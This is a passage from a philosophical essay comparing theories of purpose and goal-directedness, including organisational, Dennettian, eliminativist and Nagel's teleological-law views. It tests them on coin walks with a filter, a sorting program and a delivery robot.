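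Barandiaran and Rama test their account on a mistake that infants make at 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A several times, and the infant finds it each time. The adult then hides it in place B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A again. They explain the mistake, without referring to evolution, as a mismatch between the infant's goal of getting the toy and a way of reaching that repetition has made stable. Infants do much better if they search for the toy at B standing up instead of sitting, which fits an explanation based on coordinated movement.

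It is less clear why self-maintenance should be the standard. Hill and colleagues note that animals sometimes sacrifice themselves, and suggest that this may help a colony survive instead. But if we can move from the animal to the colony whenever the animal's behaviour doesn't fit, the theory becomes hard to refute. A related problem arises within a single person. A smoker who runs out of cigarettes at midnight may try three shops and then cross town for more. The search maintains his web of habits but damages his body, so whether it succeeds as self-maintenance depends on which of the two we consider.

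### A good way to predict

Dennett calls his predictive test of purpose the intentional stance, and the duplicate passes it as easily as the original. Steve, in the forum dialogue, reads Dennett as denying that there are any deeper facts about purpose, even for hearts. He gives the example of early wings, which may have helped with balance before they helped with gliding. There was no exact moment when they became wings for gliding, but at some stage it became more useful to expect the animal to glide. This account suits evolution because sharp boundaries are rare in evolution.

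To make the idea more precise, John suggests that if the shortest way to describe some data is as the best means of meeting an objective, then it is reasonable to treat the data as the product of aiming at that objective. He applies this to Steve's example of a pile of driftwood whose pieces fit together into a sphere.

The same reasoning applies to the coin walks. Recording 100 four-step walks takes 400 bits. If every walk ends at +2, only four walks are possible, so each takes 2 bits and the total falls to 200 bits, plus the bits needed to state the rule. If the rule takes 50 bits, we save 150. For a single walk, the same 50-bit rule saves only 2 bits. So a batch of surviving walks can look aimed at +2 by this measure even when no single walk does.

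The saving depends on what we leave out. To get 100 survivors, the fair coin has to produce about 400 walks, and the rule about +2 doesn't shorten the record of those tosses. Samengo (2017) makes the general point in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* with a version of Maxwell's demon that operates a door between two chambers of gas, letting molecules pass only to the left. If we look only at the gas, it seems to have the goal of shrinking into the left chamber. If we include the demon's memory, which still records where every molecule came from, the apparent loss of disorder vanishes. Samengo concludes that whether a system is goal-directed depends on where an observer draws its boundary.

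This doesn't make goal-directedness arbitrary, because some boundaries give better predictions than others. Samengo imagines a demon that doesn't work on weekends. Anyone who thought the gas itself had the goal of shrinking would wrongly predict that it shrinks on weekends too.

A harder question is whose predictions count. A being that could calculate the path of every atom could predict a chess player's moves without referring to purposes, so on the simplest reading of Dennett's account, the player would have a goal for us but not for that being. Dennett can answer that the pattern in the player's behaviour exists whether or not a particular observer needs it to make predictions. But his account still has trouble explaining mistakes. "It seeks lamps" predicts a moth's behaviour around a light bulb very well, and by that description a moth circling the bulb is succeeding. To call its behaviour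 a mistake, we need some reason to prefer a description that predicts it less well.

### Doing without purpose

Eliminativists conclude that nothing has a purpose. Harrop (2025) argues in *Spinoza on Teleology, Action, and Explanatory Overdetermination* that Spinoza was an early example, rejecting all teleological explanation. Harrop traces this partly to Spinoza's naturalism, the view that the same laws govern everything, and partly to his accounts of action and adequate causes. For Spinoza, a cause is adequate if we can clearly understand its effect through it.

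According to the argument for eliminativism, if signals in a man's nerves fully explain why he walked to the bakery, his goal of getting bread seems to add nothing to the explanation. Likewise, a complete list of a computer's electrical states would explain everything it did without reference to a goal.

But that list covers only one run. If the lift closes, the delivery robot takes the ramp, and its list of electrical states is different. A separate list for every possible obstacle would be accurate, but it wouldn't bring out the fact that all the successful runs end in U2. The argument also assumes that the man's wish and his nerve signals are rival explanations, when they may be the same cause under two descriptions. An eliminativist can accept both points and still refuse to call the pattern a purpose, but his view is then much less radical than it sounded.

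### Laws that favour an outcome

In his 2012 book *Mind and Cosmos*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (not the Ernest Nagel who defined plasticity and persistence) instead proposed that nature may have teleological laws in addition to the laws of physics.

Yates (2013) reconstructs Thomas Nagel's reasoning in a review of Nagel's *Mind and Cosmos*. Suppose physics explains how brains evolved, and separate principles explain which brain states are conscious. If the physical laws have nothing to do with consciousness, it is a coincidence that they produced brains that can be conscious. Laws that favour conscious life would remove the coincidence.

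Nagel requires that the ordinary laws leave several futures open, and that the states that lead toward life be more probable than physics alone makes them, "simply because they are on the path toward a certain outcome". He drew on an analysis of teleological causation by the philosophers John Hawthorne and Daniel Nolan. They suggest that an end seems less strange as a cause if we think of causes as whatever can figure in a "because" answer to a "why" question. On this approach, a law could make a step more probable the faster it leads toward the outcome. Nothing has to travel back from the future, and the outcome may never happen.

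Such a law would be quite different from a filter, even if the finished records looked the same. For example, a law could make every walk of four tosses end at +2 while keeping the successful walks in their usual proportions. The table compares this law with the fair coin and its filter, and with the guided coin, which is steered by stored probabilities. In the last row, someone adds a trap that ends any walk that reaches −1 but does not update the stored probabilities.

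| | Fair coin with filter | Guided coin | Teleological law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First step is up, counting all walks | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Walks that miss +2 | 12 in 16 | none | none |
| Reaches +2 after a forced first step down | 1 in 8 | always | always |
| Someone erases the record of the position | tosses unchanged | steering fails | steering continues |
| First step is up after someone sets the trap | 1/2 | 3/4 | always |

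The first three rows can reveal a filter. The last two help distinguish the law from a mechanism, because the law needs no stored information and depends on where each step actually leads. The experimenter would still have to rule out a hidden signal from the trap to the coin.

Nagel's law need not be so strong, and a weak one would be hard to detect. If it raised the chance of heads from 50 to 51 per cent, it would take about 22,500 tosses for the expected excess of heads to reach three standard errors. In chemistry, one could test for such a law by running a reaction with two possible products in two sets of flasks. In one set, the first product could go on to form molecules that copy themselves. In the other, the experimenter would block a later step in that process. An undiscovered force that simply favoured the first product would do so in both sets, but a teleological law would favour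 it only where it could lead to life.

The history of life on Earth is much weaker evidence, because a filter has already acted on it. Even if life arose on only one planet in a billion, everyone who wondered about it would live on a planet where it had arisen. So the improbability of our past doesn't show that a law favoured it, just as the surviving walks don't show that the coin was biased. To test for such a law, we would need a sample that includes the failures, such as many other planets or experiments.

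The writer Michael Chorost defended Nagel by citing scientists who think that cells emerge from geochemistry as reliably as rocks do. Miller (2013), in *Thomas Nagel and Natural Teleology*, replies that even if life was inevitable, this would show only that earlier causes determined its rise, not that it happened for the sake of anything.

The Chronicle of Higher Education described a storm of rebuttals to Nagel's book, with much of the anger directed at natural teleology. Yates gives better reasons to doubt it. Nagel often writes as if explaining something meant making it probable, but smoking can explain a death from lung cancer even though most heavy smokers don't die of it. If science required every event to be probable, and physics left the future open, we would need teleological laws for ordinary events too, such as a pleasant afternoon. Nagel wants them only for remarkable things such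 as consciousness, and Yates suspects that what counts as remarkable depends partly on us. Natural teleology also doesn't provide a standard of failure by itself, because a law that makes life more likely doesn't imply that a lifeless planet has failed.

Tugby's *Teleology* defends another non-reductive view, which doesn't depend on laws of this kind. It grounds many goals in powers, such as the power of salt to dissolve. A power seems to be directed at an outcome that may never happen, since salt can stay dry for ever. But if being directed at an outcome is enough for having a goal, goals are so common that having one hardly distinguishes a planner from salt.

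### Three cases

We apply these theories to three simple systems. The first is the fair coin, with a filter that goes once through a batch of walks and keeps those that end at +2. The second is the sorting program that repeats its passes until it makes no swaps. The third is the delivery robot with a stored destination and a model of the building. The table shows whether, under these theories, each system has the purpose we would naturally give it, which is reaching +2 for the coin and filter, sorting the list for the program, and delivering to U2 for the robot.

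| Theory | Coin and filter | Sorting program | Delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical | Not the coin; the filter, if someone designed it | Yes, from its designer | Yes, from its designer |
| Present dynamics | No | Yes | Yes |
| McShea's fields | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Organisational | No | No | No |
| Intentional stance | Only the kept batch, if we ignore the rest | Yes, though it adds little | Yes |
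| Eliminativism | No | No | No |
| Teleological laws | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

The coin doesn't have the purpose of reaching +2 under any theory. The filter can have a function if someone built it to keep the walks that reach +2, but the tosses don't share that function.

The theories disagree more about the sorting program. It recovers from a scrambled list, which satisfies a present-dynamics theory. We can also describe it as aiming at a sorted list, but its rule is so short that this description saves little effort. The program is difficult for McShea's theory because each swap depends only on two neighbours. Babcock and McShea say that such sideways interactions between things of similar size don't produce persistence, yet here they seem to. A defender of the theory could count the machine that applies the rule along the whole list as the enclosing structure.

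The robot raises another difficulty for McShea. The building that encloses it is the same whether the parcel is for U1 or U2. Where the robot goes depends on a room name in its memory, which is smaller than the robot. One could treat the sender's wishes as a larger social field, but the robot would finish the delivery even if the sender changed her mind and told nobody.

Most of the disagreement about these three systems is over the word "purpose". An organisational theorist and a follower of Dennett both expect the robot to take the ramp if the lift closes, and neither expects it to look after itself unless someone has programmed it to. If they dropped the word and said only that the robot represents U2, plans a route there and doesn't maintain itself, they would have no disagreement left to test. The word can still mislead, because someone who hears that the robot has a purpose, as an animal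 does, may expect it to protect itself or to care when it fails.

The same is true of standards of failure. Suppose the sender wants the parcel in U2 but types U1, and the robot delivers it to U1. The robot has failed by the standard of her wishes but succeeded by the standard of its stored destination. Both judgments are true, and further study of the robot wouldn't show that either standard is the real one. In living things the possible standards usually give the same result, because past selection favoured bodies that maintain themselves. They give different results for the duplicate with the leaking valve, which is why philosophers who agree about everything its heart will do still disagree about whether the heart is failing.

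Thomas Nagel's disagreement with the others is partly about facts, since a law that favours life would change how often certain events happen. Babcock and McShea also make a factual claim, that wishes physically surround the thoughts they guide. Better brain research could show that claim to be wrong, whatever we decide to call a purpose.
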